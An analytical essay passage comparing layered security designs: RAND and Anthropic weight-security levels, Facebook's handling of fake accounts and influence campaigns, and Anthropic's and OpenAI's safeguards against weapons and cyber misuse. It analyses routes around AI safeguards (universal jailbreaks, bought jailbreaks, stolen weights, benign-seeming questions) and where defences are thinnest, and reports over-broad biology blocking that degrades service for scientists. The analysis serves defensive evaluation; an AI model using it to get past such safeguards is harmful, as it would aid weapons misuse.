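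Some of the strictest SL3 controls are therefore aimed at people who have permission to use the weights. These people normally can't read the weights directly. They might have to use an interface that the security team has checked, or run their code in an environment that releases less than 1% of the weights' total size per year. SL3 also limits the number of people who can copy the weights to 20. At SL2, RAND leaves insiders out of the threat model but warns that they are one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

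All of these levels rest on expert judgement. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but not about the top two. Some thought the SL3 controls would be enough against every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. The eight layers were therefore a target that nobody had shown would work.

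RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* has since extended this approach from model weights to the techniques behind AI progress, again with five cumulative levels matched to the five categories of attacker. Insiders are even harder to deal with here, because an employee can give away some techniques in a short conversation, while a limit on how fast data leaves a server can protect a file as large as a model's weights.

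### Anthropic's security standard

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines security standards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), by attacker and refers to RAND's report as guidance. The ASL-2 security standard is meant to stop most opportunistic attackers, much like RAND's SL2. ASL-3 covers hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organizations, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. The policy describes a future ASL-4 standard that would protect against theft by states.

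ASL-3 explicitly excludes from its scope state programmes that specifically target Anthropic and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can develop new attacks using zero-days. Anthropic reasons that a model which needs only ASL-3 protection shouldn't meaningfully increase these groups' ability to do harm, and its policy requires further testing to confirm this.

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic also narrowed the standard's coverage of employees. The previous version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", while version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called this a minor revision in its public log. The same month, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced Claude Opus 4, the first model released under the standard.

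ASL-3's exclusion of "sophisticated" insiders is broader than it sounds because Anthropic's policy defines them by their access. A sophisticated insider has continuing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access, while a "basic" insider has neither. An employee with no special skill at theft therefore counts as sophisticated if their job involves the weights. RAND's strictest SL3 controls are meant to restrain these same people. ASL-3 and SL3 have similar names and cover many of the same outsiders, but they differ on the insiders best placed to steal a model.

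Anthropic gave a separate reason for each danger that triggers ASL-3. The first danger is that a model could help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic argued that this danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. The few employees who could steal the model therefore wouldn't change the risk much. The second danger is that a model could do the work of a junior AI researcher. For this one, Anthropic worried mainly that the model would sabotage work inside the company, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

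The first argument is plausible on likelihood, since anyone with an account can attempt a jailbreak and few people can get near the weights. But one employee who posted the weights online could give an unguarded model to everyone able to run it. A developer can fix a jailbreak but can't recall weights that people have already copied. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The exclusion is therefore justified only if insider theft is unlikely enough to outweigh the greater harm it would cause, and the policy estimates neither the likelihood nor the harm.

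Anthropic's published plans for ASL-3 included temporary access to the weights, approval by more than one person, and a programme for reporting insider risks. These controls could still apply to the excluded insiders, but Anthropic no longer had to show that they would be enough. Anthropic (2026) replaced version 2.2 with a rewritten policy in February 2026.

### Who answers for the strongest attackers

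Both the nuclear rules and Anthropic's policy leave out the strongest attackers, but for different reasons. The nuclear exclusion is based on who should carry the burden of defence, and its wording doesn't depend on how much harm an attack could do. Anthropic's exclusion of states depends on how much a stolen model would help them, so it should lapse as models improve. Under the policy, Anthropic expects to require ASL-4 for a model that could substantially help a state weapons programme. Accurate testing is therefore crucial, because if the tests underestimate what a model can do, the developer will leave out an attacker who would gain from stealing it.

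The nuclear rule and Anthropic's policy also differ in who is left to deal with the attackers they exclude. 10 CFR 50.13 doesn't name anyone, but a country has armed forces to respond to those it calls enemies. Anthropic's policy doesn't assign the excluded attackers to anyone. Anthropic promised to tell the US government if a model needed more than ASL-2 protection, but that notice doesn't oblige the government to defend the model. IFP, an American think tank, has proposed a national effort to reach SL5, which could give the government a share of the work, but the proposal doesn't make anyone responsible.

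Anthropic also has more power than a nuclear plant operator to change which attackers its safeguards must stop. An operator can't rewrite the design basis threat, which the NRC revised after 2001 through a published proposal and public comment. Anthropic could amend its own voluntary policy with its board's approval, after consulting an outside trust. Lists of attackers and controls supply only requirements. RAND studied how governments enforce security standards in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, and found that a working system also needs capable institutions, checks on compliance, and enforcement.

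An explicit exclusion lets outsiders see which attackers a developer does not promise to stop. A developer that claimed only to have "strong security" could have stopped covering insiders without outsiders noticing. Because Anthropic listed the attackers it covered and published its changes, readers could compare the two versions and dispute the reasons. The same policy is vaguer about misuse by customers. It requires protection against persistent attempts and refers to non-state adversaries, but it doesn't list which groups it covers or excludes.

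Attackers can also read the list, and some can move from a covered class to an excluded one. ASL-3 covered a criminal group trying to steal Anthropic's weights, but if the group bribed an employee who had access to them, the risk from that employee was out of scope. The nuclear rules close this gap by treating inside help as one of the attackers' attributes, so the operator has to plan for the armed group and its accomplice together.

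## Social platforms: automated removal for mass abuse, investigators for organized campaigns

Nuclear regulators and RAND classified attackers to set requirements, whereas Facebook (now Meta) had to deal with attackers who were already using its service. Sandberg (2018), then the company's chief operating officer, told the US Senate that its adversaries ranged from troll farms working for money to military intelligence operations.

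Facebook used a different layer at each end of that range. Automated systems removed fake accounts in bulk, many of them made for spam. Expert investigators pursued what the company called coordinated inauthentic behavior, in which groups of accounts and Pages work together to mislead people about who they are. (A Page is a public profile for a business, an organization or a public figure.)

### How Facebook divided the work

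*How Does Facebook Measure Fake Accounts?* (Schultz, 2019), written from inside the company, describes three stages in the automated layer. Facebook first blocks some attempts to create accounts, for example by refusing all traffic from certain internet addresses. It then checks new accounts at sign-up for signs such as suspicious email address patterns, and removes most of the fakes within minutes. Finally, it watches existing accounts and removes those that start to behave maliciously.

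These checks are deliberately lenient in doubtful cases. Someone who joins and sends dozens of friend requests might be a spammer or just very sociable, so Facebook waits to see how such accounts behave, which gives a patient operator time to make an account look normal.

The content of posts doesn't help much in catching such an operator either. Gleicher (2019) explained in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* that most posts in manipulation campaigns aren't provably false and would be acceptable from genuine users. Gleicher, who ran the company's work against these campaigns, therefore had investigators look for deception about who was behind the posts.

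He told CNN (2018) that finding bad actors among more than two billion users was like finding a needle in a haystack. Automated removal leaves investigators fewer accounts to search, which is the main argument for combining the two layers. Meta still reasons this way about staff time. In its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), it said better AI review would let it concentrate human expertise on "the most sensitive and difficult areas of enforcement". The argument is sound as far as it goes, since no team could sort through a billion spam accounts by hand. But removing spam doesn't make a careful campaign look any more suspicious, so someone still has to notice it.

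Facebook also matched its penalties to the type of attacker. Under the policy Gleicher described in 2019, spam and fake engagement could lead to a warning, a temporary restriction or removal. For a domestic campaign built on fake accounts, Facebook would remove every account, Page and group directly involved. For foreign campaigns and anything done on behalf of a government, it went further and would remove everything connected to the people and organizations responsible. Gleicher called it "particularly egregious" for a government to target its own citizens this way.

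### Billions of accounts, dozens of networks

Facebook removed 2.2 billion fake accounts in the first quarter of 2019, according to PBS's *Facebook says it removed 3 billion fake accounts in six months* (2019). Facebook's investigators took down just over 50 networks in the year to October 2019.

In evidence to a committee of British MPs, Meta (2026) reported removing about 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025. It also cited six investigated networks from its latest threat report, which together had about 1,450 Facebook accounts. The periods don't match exactly, but bulk removals outnumbered the Facebook accounts in investigated networks by roughly 760,000 to one.

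Meta told the MPs that its automated systems had found 99.9% of the 1.1 billion fake accounts before any user reported them. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* defines this rate as a share of the accounts Meta acted on. The rate therefore excludes fake accounts that nobody found, and the systems could be missing more than 0.1% of all fake accounts.

The number of removals is also a poor measure of protection. Schultz warned that simple attacks dominate the count. For example, one spammer might try to create a million accounts from a single address, and Facebook would remove them all before they could do harm. He preferred prevalence, the estimated share of active accounts that are fake. Prevalence excludes the spammer's million accounts, but it includes harmless mistakes such as a profile for a pet, and a campaign run from a few dozen accounts would barely change it. Neither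 figure shows whether investigators are missing organized groups.

### Following a network from detection to removal

On October 26, 2018, Facebook removed 82 Pages, groups and accounts run from Iran. The operators had mostly posed as Americans and posted about race relations, immigration and opposition to the US president. They tried to hide their identities, but a manual review traced them to Iran and found some overlap with a network Facebook had already removed (Gleicher, 2018, *Taking Down Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior from Iran*). Kerner (2018) reported that the removal came within a week of detection.

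The next month, just before the US midterm elections, the FBI tipped off Facebook about a network of accounts. Facebook blocked them immediately and investigated afterwards. Gleicher (2018), in *More Information About Last Week's Takedowns*, put the network at 36 Facebook accounts, 6 Pages and 99 Instagram accounts.

Outside tips still help platforms find organized campaigns. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a Russian network that invented a think tank, the "International Burke Institute", and populated it with AI-generated analysts. Meta found the network after OpenAI shared information about it. In the earlier calculation, the share of organized groups that got through depended mostly on whether anyone opened a case, and outside tips are one way to open more cases.

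### Turning findings into automatic blocks

When investigators find a new technique, engineers can write software to detect it, which Gleicher described as Facebook's normal practice in iTnews' *Bad actors try bespoke lies to avoid misinformation detection*. Facebook also used machine learning to apply human judgement more widely. One of its systems for detecting abusive accounts, presented in Facebook's *Fighting Abuse @Scale 2019*, learned from many rough automated labels and a small number of accurate human ones.

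Meta first reported Doppelganger, a Russian influence campaign, in 2022. It has built blocks specifically for the campaign, and says its automated systems now usually stop the campaign's advertisements before anyone sees them. Automated removal, though built for mass abuse, thus works against at least one organized group because investigators studied that group first.

Doppelganger's operators went quiet for more than a month in early 2026, then returned in March with advertisements aimed at Hungary's election. Organizations linked to Doppelganger also started smaller campaigns with different tactics. One had only 10 Facebook accounts, 7 Pages and 4 Instagram accounts, and about 1,300 accounts followed its Pages. Meta concluded that disruption displaces threats and rarely eliminates them.

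Facebook had noticed a similar shift years earlier. *Facebook Publishes New Influence Operations Report* (The Diplomat, 2021) describes operators moving from a "wholesale" to a "retail" approach as automated detection improved, using fewer resources and targeting smaller, more specific audiences. This is probably good for users, since a campaign with 1,300 followers can't persuade many people. But it also leaves investigators with more campaigns to find, each with fewer accounts that could expose it.

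Bulk removal can also hurt organized groups by cutting off their supply of fake accounts. Meta traced one network, probably working for Russian clients, to France and Spain. The network appears to have obtained some of its fake profiles from account farms, businesses that create accounts to sell. Meta separately removed about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts made in Pakistan, which it thinks somebody was storing for later use. Dormant accounts post nothing for a content classifier to check, so Meta has to recognize them by other patterns.

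So automated removal and human investigation overlap more than you'd expect from how the work is divided. They overlap most on techniques somebody has already discovered, and least on new techniques that don't look like spam.

### Honduras and Azerbaijan

Sophie Zhang worked at Facebook as a data scientist for nearly three years, until the company fired her in September 2020. On her last day she posted a 7,800-word memo to colleagues. According to *Facebook whistleblower* (Ortutay, 2021), the memo set out evidence that governments were using fake accounts to manipulate the public. She later took her story to the press.

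In Honduras, Zhang found thousands of fake accounts, Pages and other assets boosting President Juan Orlando Hernández. She wrote that Azerbaijan's ruling party used thousands more to "harass the opposition en masse" in 2019, as quoted in Global Voices' *How Azerbaijan's government abused Facebook's loopholes* (2021). According to Azerbaijan Internet Watch's *Facebook looks the other way when it comes to Azerbaijan and others*, Pages made to look like ordinary users flooded the comments of independent news outlets and opposition politicians on a strict schedule.

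The method exploited a gap in Facebook's rules. Each user was allowed one account, under a real name, but The Guardian (2021) reported that Facebook had no such rule for Pages, which could like, share and comment much as accounts do. One person could therefore use a genuine account to run many Pages posing as different people, and software looking for fake accounts was unlikely to flag that account.

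The investigators should have handled a campaign like this, but Facebook at first resisted calling the Honduran activity coordinated inauthentic behavior, partly because of the same gap. The company defined authenticity in terms of accounts, and the campaign used Pages. This was a common-mode failure, because automated removal and investigation worked in completely different ways but failed together through a shared definition.

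Zhang wrote in her memo that Facebook's leaders took nine months to act on Honduras, and that the operators were back two weeks after the removal. She also wrote that the company began looking into the Azerbaijan case a year after she reported it. The Canary, a left-wing British news site, reports a delay of nearly a year or longer before removal in both cases. Facebook already had the policy that treated a government's manipulation of its own citizens as especially serious when it took up the Azerbaijan case. The policy set the penalty, but nobody had made such cases a priority for investigators.

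Zhang said she was told that priority went to cases in the United States or western Europe, and to cases involving foreign adversaries such as Russia and Iran. Investigators can't pursue every case, so they have to rank them somehow. But this ranking left some countries much less protected than others, even though Facebook had one team and one set of rules for all of them.

Zhang wasn't one of these investigators. In *I saw millions compromise their Facebook accounts to fuel fake engagement* (2021), she explains that her job was stopping fake likes, comments and shares, and that she did the political work in her spare time. The side of the company that dealt with mass abuse had spotted two organized campaigns, but the handover to the people meant to deal with them failed.

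Facebook rejected Zhang's description of its priorities. A spokesperson said it had specialized teams pursuing abuse around the world and had removed more than 100 networks, about half of them domestic. This fairly answers any claim that Facebook cared only about foreign interference, but it doesn't explain why these two cases waited so long. Zhang saw only part of the company's workload and may not have known about the investigators' other work. Facebook eventually removed both operations, so the dispute is mainly about speed and priorities.

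### Meta's programme in 2025 and 2026

Meta still divides the work in much the same way. Its *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) describes expert investigations that detect new behaviour and large-scale detection that keeps known actors out. Meta published threat reports quarterly into 2025, then covered two quarters in one report that December and moved to two reports a year in 2026.

The two reports from 2026 describe 18 networks, compared with more than 50 in the year to October 2019. This could mean that there are fewer campaigns, that Meta is looking less hard, or that it writes up fewer of the ones it finds. The published figures don't show which explanation is right.

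Meta has also narrowed whom it removes. Facebook's *May 2021 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021) said the company removed both authentic and fake accounts if they were directly involved in an operation. In December 2025, Meta revised its policy to help uninvolved communities stay on the platform when a campaign has targeted or co-opted them.

Some recent cases resemble the ones Zhang raised. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a domestic Pakistani network that promoted the central government, though it doesn't say whether the government ran the network or how long Meta took to act. Every network in the August 2026 report used generative AI in some form, and Meta says it found them through behaviour and technical traces, which are hard to disguise completely. That is encouraging, but the report covers only the networks Meta caught.

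### What carries over to AI services

Meta now protects its own AI models with refusal training, classifiers and action against particularly persistent users. During about a month of monitoring for cyber misuse, nearly 92% of the prompts its classifier flagged involved developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), and only 1% involved evading detection. Meta infers that most of the users who sent the flagged prompts were at an early stage of an attack. It acknowledges that the results depend on where and how it monitors, and a group that disguised its requests well would not appear in them.

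The failure in Honduras could easily happen at an AI company. A classifier team might notice odd accounts that break no rule it enforces, while investigators decline the case because it doesn't meet their definition of an organized threat. Assigning each layer to a class of attacker makes this more likely unless someone is responsible for cases that fit neither class.

Outsiders would have far more trouble discovering it at an AI company. Facebook comments are public, so journalists could check Zhang's claims. Under one post by an Azerbaijani outlet, 294 of the top 300 comments came from inauthentic Pages. *Coordinated link sharing on Facebook* (2025) analysed 11.2 million posts from 16,169 popular Pages, looking for signs of coordination in how fast and how often they shared links. Nobody outside an AI company can do this with its users' conversations. When Anthropic publishes findings about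 accounts it has banned, readers have to rely largely on the company's description of what happened.

Some misuse of AI becomes visible later, such as when an influence campaign posts text a model wrote. But private help with a weapon or a break-in may leave no public trace until someone uses it.

Slow investigation also does more damage when the harm lies in a single answer, because banning an AI account can't take back the answers the model has already given. An influence campaign needs months to gather followers, and Meta removed one Iranian network, which had started in the summer of 2025, before it could build a real audience.

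## Anthropic's safeguards against weapons misuse: one answer for each route of attack

Anthropic designed its safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons for an attacker who needs many answers, which means that acting after the first harmful answer can still help. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the public version of an internal assessment, argues that these safeguards were good enough for the company's newest models. It describes seven routes by which an attacker could get help from a model and gives a separate argument about each.

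Protecting each route of attack with its own measures comes close to assigning safeguard layers to different classes of attacker, because the routes require different resources. Anyone can copy a jailbreak from a website, but stealing a model's weights takes a skilled team. The match is inexact because one person can try several routes.

### A novice who needs help for weeks

Anthropic's policy required safeguards that were "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic took this to mean putting significant obstacles in the most likely paths to a weapon, and rejected a stricter reading that would require blocking every path. When Anthropic made the commitment, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, and its main aim was to end that.

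Anthropic had in mind an attacker with a basic scientific education and no expertise in weapons. After consulting biosecurity specialists, it expected such a person to spend weeks or months on the project and ask the model dozens of questions. A jailbreak would help them only if it worked on most of those questions and left the answers detailed and accurate. Anthropic calls such a jailbreak a "highly effective universal jailbreak".

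Anthropic provisionally excluded attackers who quickly get a good plan from the model and then carry it out alone. It was unsure how likely such an attack was, and said only that the safeguards should reduce this risk too. The exclusion matters because several of the safeguards take days to work, so they can interrupt a two-month project but are too slow to stop someone who asks all their questions in one afternoon. At launch, Anthropic also said the measures were not meant to stop non-universal jailbreaks or to withhold single facts that are easy to find elsewhere.

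### Blocking answers and finding jailbreaks

The main new layer was a set of real-time classifiers that Anthropic calls Constitutional Classifiers. To train them, its staff write a "constitution" that sorts uses of the model into prohibited, clearly permissible, and possibly permissible but related to a threat. They then generate artificial examples of each kind.

At first these classifiers covered only biological weapons, as Anthropic noted in a companion report, although the standard they were meant to meet also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The older protections, mainly refusal training and general misuse detection, still handled requests about chemical weapons.

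Anthropic also looks for jailbreaks that get past the classifiers. Slower, more powerful classifiers review conversations afterwards, which Anthropic calls offline monitoring. A bug bounty pays outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak, and contractors watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks on offer. Once Anthropic knows about a jailbreak, it can usually retrain the classifiers to block it.

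Finally, some customers with a legitimate need can use the model without the real-time classifiers. Anthropic vets them by hand and monitors what they do.

### How many measures guard each route

The table lists the measures Anthropic cites in its argument about each route. Anthropic didn't count how many of them are independent. In the counts here, a measure is independent if it could stop the attacker after everything else in the row had failed, and measures that only work together count once.

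| Route | Measures Anthropic relies on | Measures that work without the others |
|---|---|---|
| A publicly known universal jailbreak | Classifiers make one hard to find; the bug bounty, red-teaming and threat intelligence reveal it, and retraining blocks it | Two: the classifiers, and the process of finding and fixing |
| A universal jailbreak the attacker finds alone | Classifiers, as above; somebody else finds the same jailbreak and Anthropic fixes it | Two, but the fix depends on somebody else's discovery |
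| A universal jailbreak the attacker buys | As above; the purchase itself also risks detection | Two, with the same dependence |
| Abuse of trusted access | Vetting and monitoring of trusted customers; for stolen credentials, also the customer's own security and a watch for leaked keys | Two against an impostor, three against a thief |
| Stolen weights, used privately | Security controls on the weights | One set of controls |
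| Stolen weights, which the thief makes available to others | Security controls; noticing the copy and getting it shut down | Two |
| Questions that seem benign | Classifiers designed to block harmful help obtained this way | One |

The real-time classifiers appear in four of the seven rows, so they are the part of the stack most likely to make several defenses fail at once. Retraining them is also the fix for attacks that get through, so an attack they can't learn to recognize would defeat the fix too. None of the seven arguments relies on refusal training. Anthropic notes that public jailbreaks already get around the refusals of most AI models.

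A jailbreak that an attacker discovers independently is dangerous only if the attacker finds it well before everyone else. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, because bounty hunters, red-teamers and people who post jailbreaks online are all searching too. The argument is good for novices, who probably won't outpace the professionals, but weaker for skilled attackers who try an original approach, since nobody else may be exploring it.

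For a bought jailbreak to help a weapon-maker, somebody has to find it early and sell it only to people who keep quiet, and the weapon-maker has to be among the buyers. Anthropic judges this combination unlikely, but the events aren't independent, because a high enough price makes several of them likely at once. Anthropic's top bounty works out at $520 an hour if a jailbreak takes 50 hours to find, and a seller who can get more on the black market has a reason to avoid the bounty and keep the method exclusive. Anthropic recognizes this danger and promises to look for signs that jailbreaks are worth more than it pays.

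Offline monitoring could make the defenses against both of these routes less dependent on outsiders, since it can spot a jailbreak in the attacker's own conversations. Anthropic lists it elsewhere as a way to learn about jailbreaks, but doesn't use it in its argument about either route. If it works well enough to catch a single careful user, the dependence in the table is less serious than it looks, but Anthropic published no figure for how often it catches such users.

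Anthropic relies on different measures for the routes that bypass the classifiers. This makes the safeguards more independent, since a flaw in the classifiers doesn't help anyone steal the weights. But it provides little redundancy, because security controls are the only measure against private use of stolen weights. They include more than 100 new controls, so a thief faces several obstacles, but the security standard doesn't cover theft by employees who can get access to systems that process the weights.

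### What the tests showed

The best evidence that universal jailbreaks are hard to find comes from a public challenge. Participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model guarded by an earlier version of the classifiers, and they saw a grader's score for each answer. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got answers to all eight. Anthropic estimates that these four needed 50 hours on average, and at least 33 each.

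This supports the claim that sustained help is hard to get. It is much less reassuring about an attacker who needs only one answer, because 339 people got one. Four out of 339 is also not the rate at which the safeguards would fail to stop novices, because novices could have copied a working method if one of the four had posted it.

The participants had a grader to confirm that an answer was right, an advantage a real attacker lacks. But the test may overstate how robust the classifiers in use were. Anthropic warned that those classifiers might be less robust because they were smaller models and were meant to raise fewer false alarms. They also covered biology, while the challenge was about chemistry, and Anthropic had found that some questions are easier to jailbreak than others.

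Anthropic used a collection of earlier attacks to test the classifiers it was preparing to release. The classifiers blocked 98.3% of the attacks, compared with 93.1% for a previous version that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming. The improvement is encouraging, but the test doesn't measure how the classifiers would handle new attacks.

Jailbreaks can also make a model's answers worse. In the public challenge, passing answers earned about 69% of the total points earned by answers from a model with no safeguards, although they scored slightly higher on one of the eight questions. Participants moved on as soon as they passed, so some could probably have got more detail by continuing.

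A separate trial tested whether a jailbroken model was still useful. Anthropic gave 24 people with scientific backgrounds but no biology experience up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a safeguarded model plus a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet search group, while the group using the model without safeguards did significantly better than both. The groups were small and the trial tested only one jailbreak. Anthropic cautioned that other jailbreaks might not degrade the model's answers as much.

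Anthropic tested how well it could repair the classifiers on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming, which it divided by date. A language model produced variations on the older attacks, and engineers trained a classifier on these variations. The success rate of the newer attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the false alarm rate on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Building a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took an hour or two, though deploying it could take days.

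The newer attacks came from the same red-teaming data as the older ones, so they may have been fairly similar. Anthropic says in its companion report that retraining helps less against attacks unlike those used in the retraining. The 0.53% figure is therefore a better guide to variations on known jailbreaks than to new kinds of jailbreak.

From all this, Anthropic expected that a highly effective public jailbreak would generally be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or at most 36 to 73 days a year. How those days are spread matters as much as how many there are, because a run of five weeks might cover most of a weapons project, while scattered single days would leave it repeatedly interrupted. An attacker could also save up dozens of questions and ask them all on a day when a jailbreak was available, but could not then consult the model when something later went wrong in the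 laboratory.

### Layers in sequence or side by side

Anthropic's policy called for successive layers of safeguards, "each designed to catch misuse attempts that might pass through previous barriers". In October 2024, Anthropic planned four layers: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring, and a process for detecting and fixing jailbreaks.

The 2025 safeguards follow that design only on the three jailbreak routes. There, an attacker first meets the model's refusals and then the classifiers. If both fail, Anthropic has several ways to discover the jailbreak and block it, but only after the attacker has used it. These later layers therefore stop a "misuse attempt" only if the term means the whole weapons project rather than one conversation. An attacker who needs only one conversation faces little beyond the refusals and the classifiers.

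On the other routes, the layers mostly don't back each other up. Classifiers don't screen someone who runs stolen weights on their own computers, and a trusted customer has permission to bypass them. Overall, the evidence points to a design with one main safeguard for each route, plus a slower second defence against jailbreaks. This design is reasonable against the novice Anthropic assumed, who probably can't steal weights or pass as a laboratory, but it is weaker against an attacker with the resources to choose among all seven routes.

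In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic kept the same basic division between publicly known universal jailbreaks and "other threat variants".

### Cheaper and stronger classifiers

Anthropic's first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to the company, but it increased compute use by 23.7%, and participants in a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced a successor that needs far less compute.

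The new system works in two stages. A low-compute probe checks the model's internal activity (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) in every conversation. If the probe flags something, a stronger classifier examines the question and answer together and uses the probe's results to make the final decision. In red-teaming, checking the question and answer together rather than separately cut successful jailbreaks by more than half. Anthropic reports that 1,700 hours of testing found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak, and that the system adds about 1% more computation.

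The two stages don't work as separate layers, however, because the stronger classifier checks only what the first probe flags. An attack gets through if either stage misses it. Suppose each stage independently missed 5% of attacks, an invented figure. Then 9.75% of attacks would get through, compared with 0.25% if either stage could block an attack alone. Anthropic can reduce the problem by setting the first stage to flag anything even slightly suspicious, since a false alarm there only uses some extra computing.

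The system does gain some useful diversity in its second stage, where Anthropic found that the probe and the classifier catch different things.

### CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic no longer plans only for novice attackers. Its policy now has separate thresholds for two kinds of chemical and biological danger. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 defines them by what a model could do for different people.

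A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. These are essentially the same attackers as in 2025. CB-2 concerns new weapons, and a model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

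Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, as it had with earlier models, and used much the same measures as in 2025. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but said this was much less clear than before. In one exercise, six pairs, each with a biologist and an expert in using language models, designed a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three pairs with a generalist biologist beat all three pairs with a specialist. Graders estimated that each pair's 16 hours of work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. However, testers found that the model rarely had original ideas and often went along with flawed plans.

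Anthropic had revised the CB-2 threshold two weeks before the release, saying the new wording better matched the threat. It judged that the model fell short of the threshold, but this mattered less because Anthropic added safeguards against expert teams anyway.

Anthropic's 2025 safeguards had only one measure against seemingly benign questions and one against the private use of stolen weights. These two routes should suit a well-resourced team best, so a change to that kind of attacker exposes the the safeguards where they are thinnest.

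Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 security against theft, but acknowledged that a sophisticated, well-resourced state "could have a significant chance" of reaching the unguarded model's biological abilities if it made a determined attempt. It didn't think such states were prioritizing this, or that its model was easier to reach than others on the market. Both points may be true, but they concern states' priorities and competitors' models, and neither adds a layer of protection.

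### One model under two names

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 is for the general public. Mythos 5 lifts some of the safeguards for vetted users, starting with organizations that defend important software.

Anthropic previously used classifiers to block a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the company was no longer certain this was enough, because well-resourced attackers might want help with risky research and models had become better at real scientific work. For now, Anthropic has extended the classifiers to most requests about biology and chemistry. In its apps, these requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and the user is notified. Customers who build on the model directly get a refusal unless they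 set up the same rerouting.

This strengthens the defence against seemingly benign questions, since the classifier now only has to recognize biology rather than a harmful purpose. The broad classifier was built with expert teams in mind but also catches novices, and the narrower blocking classifiers remain in place. Anthropic also began keeping all conversations with these models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. This second measure is weaker if the attacker uses several accounts.

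The biology safeguards make the service worse for legitimate scientists. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of biology questions that trigger the switch "sometimes comically" broad. Anthropic says the new safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions across all subjects, but biologists presumably run into them far more often. Anthropic planned to let selected researchers use the model with the biology safeguards lifted and the cyber safeguards still on. Because each exemption covers only one field, a stolen or fraudulent biology account doesn't also give access to the model's hacking abilities.

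Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, a jailbreak that fully defeated Fable's classifiers would also bypass the identity check. Anthropic's launch announcement reports robustness tests for cybersecurity but none for biology. An external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but the UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

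Three days after the release, Anthropic suspended both models because of a US government export control directive. It later made Fable 5 available again worldwide. In September 2026 it released another such pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The *System Card* (2026) for the new versions again puts the model below CB-2, and Anthropic kept the broad biology safeguards.

The same month, Anthropic (2026) reported on misuse it had disrupted since December 2025, including biological misuse. All but one of the cases involved its less capable models. This is weak evidence that the new safeguards work, since Fable 5 had been public for less than three months of that period and the report covers only misuse that Anthropic found.

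### Conversations the classifiers never read

In the most serious known failure of these safeguards, Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not run on some conversations with contractors. Anthropic disclosed the failure, which involved none of the seven routes, in its August 2026 Risk Report. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed the safeguards, until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

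Those conversations were not covered by classifiers, the measure that appears in four of the seven rows. A contractor who wanted help with a weapon would have needed only a way around the model's refusals, not a universal jailbreak. Contractors are presumably easier to identify than anonymous customers, and a missing classifier doesn't mean that anyone misused the model. But the bug bounty and black-market monitoring couldn't have revealed the problem, because both are meant to find ways to beat a classifier that is running. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the disclosure led Anthropic to consider the risk from known types of weapon more serious, though it still rated that risk no higher than "low".

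In 2025, Anthropic considered what would happen if its classifiers went down and its models answered harmful questions. It called this worse than a period when a universal jailbreak was available, but expected it to be rare. It also promised to keep an inventory of its models across products and check that the classifiers still covered them. That check was the safeguard most likely to catch the gap, but for eleven months it either didn't include the contractors' conversations or didn't work.

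## OpenAI's cyber safeguards: refusal, monitoring, account enforcement and verified access

Anthropic's broad biology classifiers send legitimate scientists to a weaker model, a drawback the company accepted. A similar block on cybersecurity would affect everyone who tests software for weaknesses, because they need the same techniques as attackers. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in code, which might come from a programmer who plans to fix them or a criminal who plans to exploit them.

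OpenAI judges users as well as requests. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document for a programming model released that February, describes four layers: training the model to refuse, monitoring conversations, taking enforcement action against accounts, and giving trusted access to users who verify their identity.

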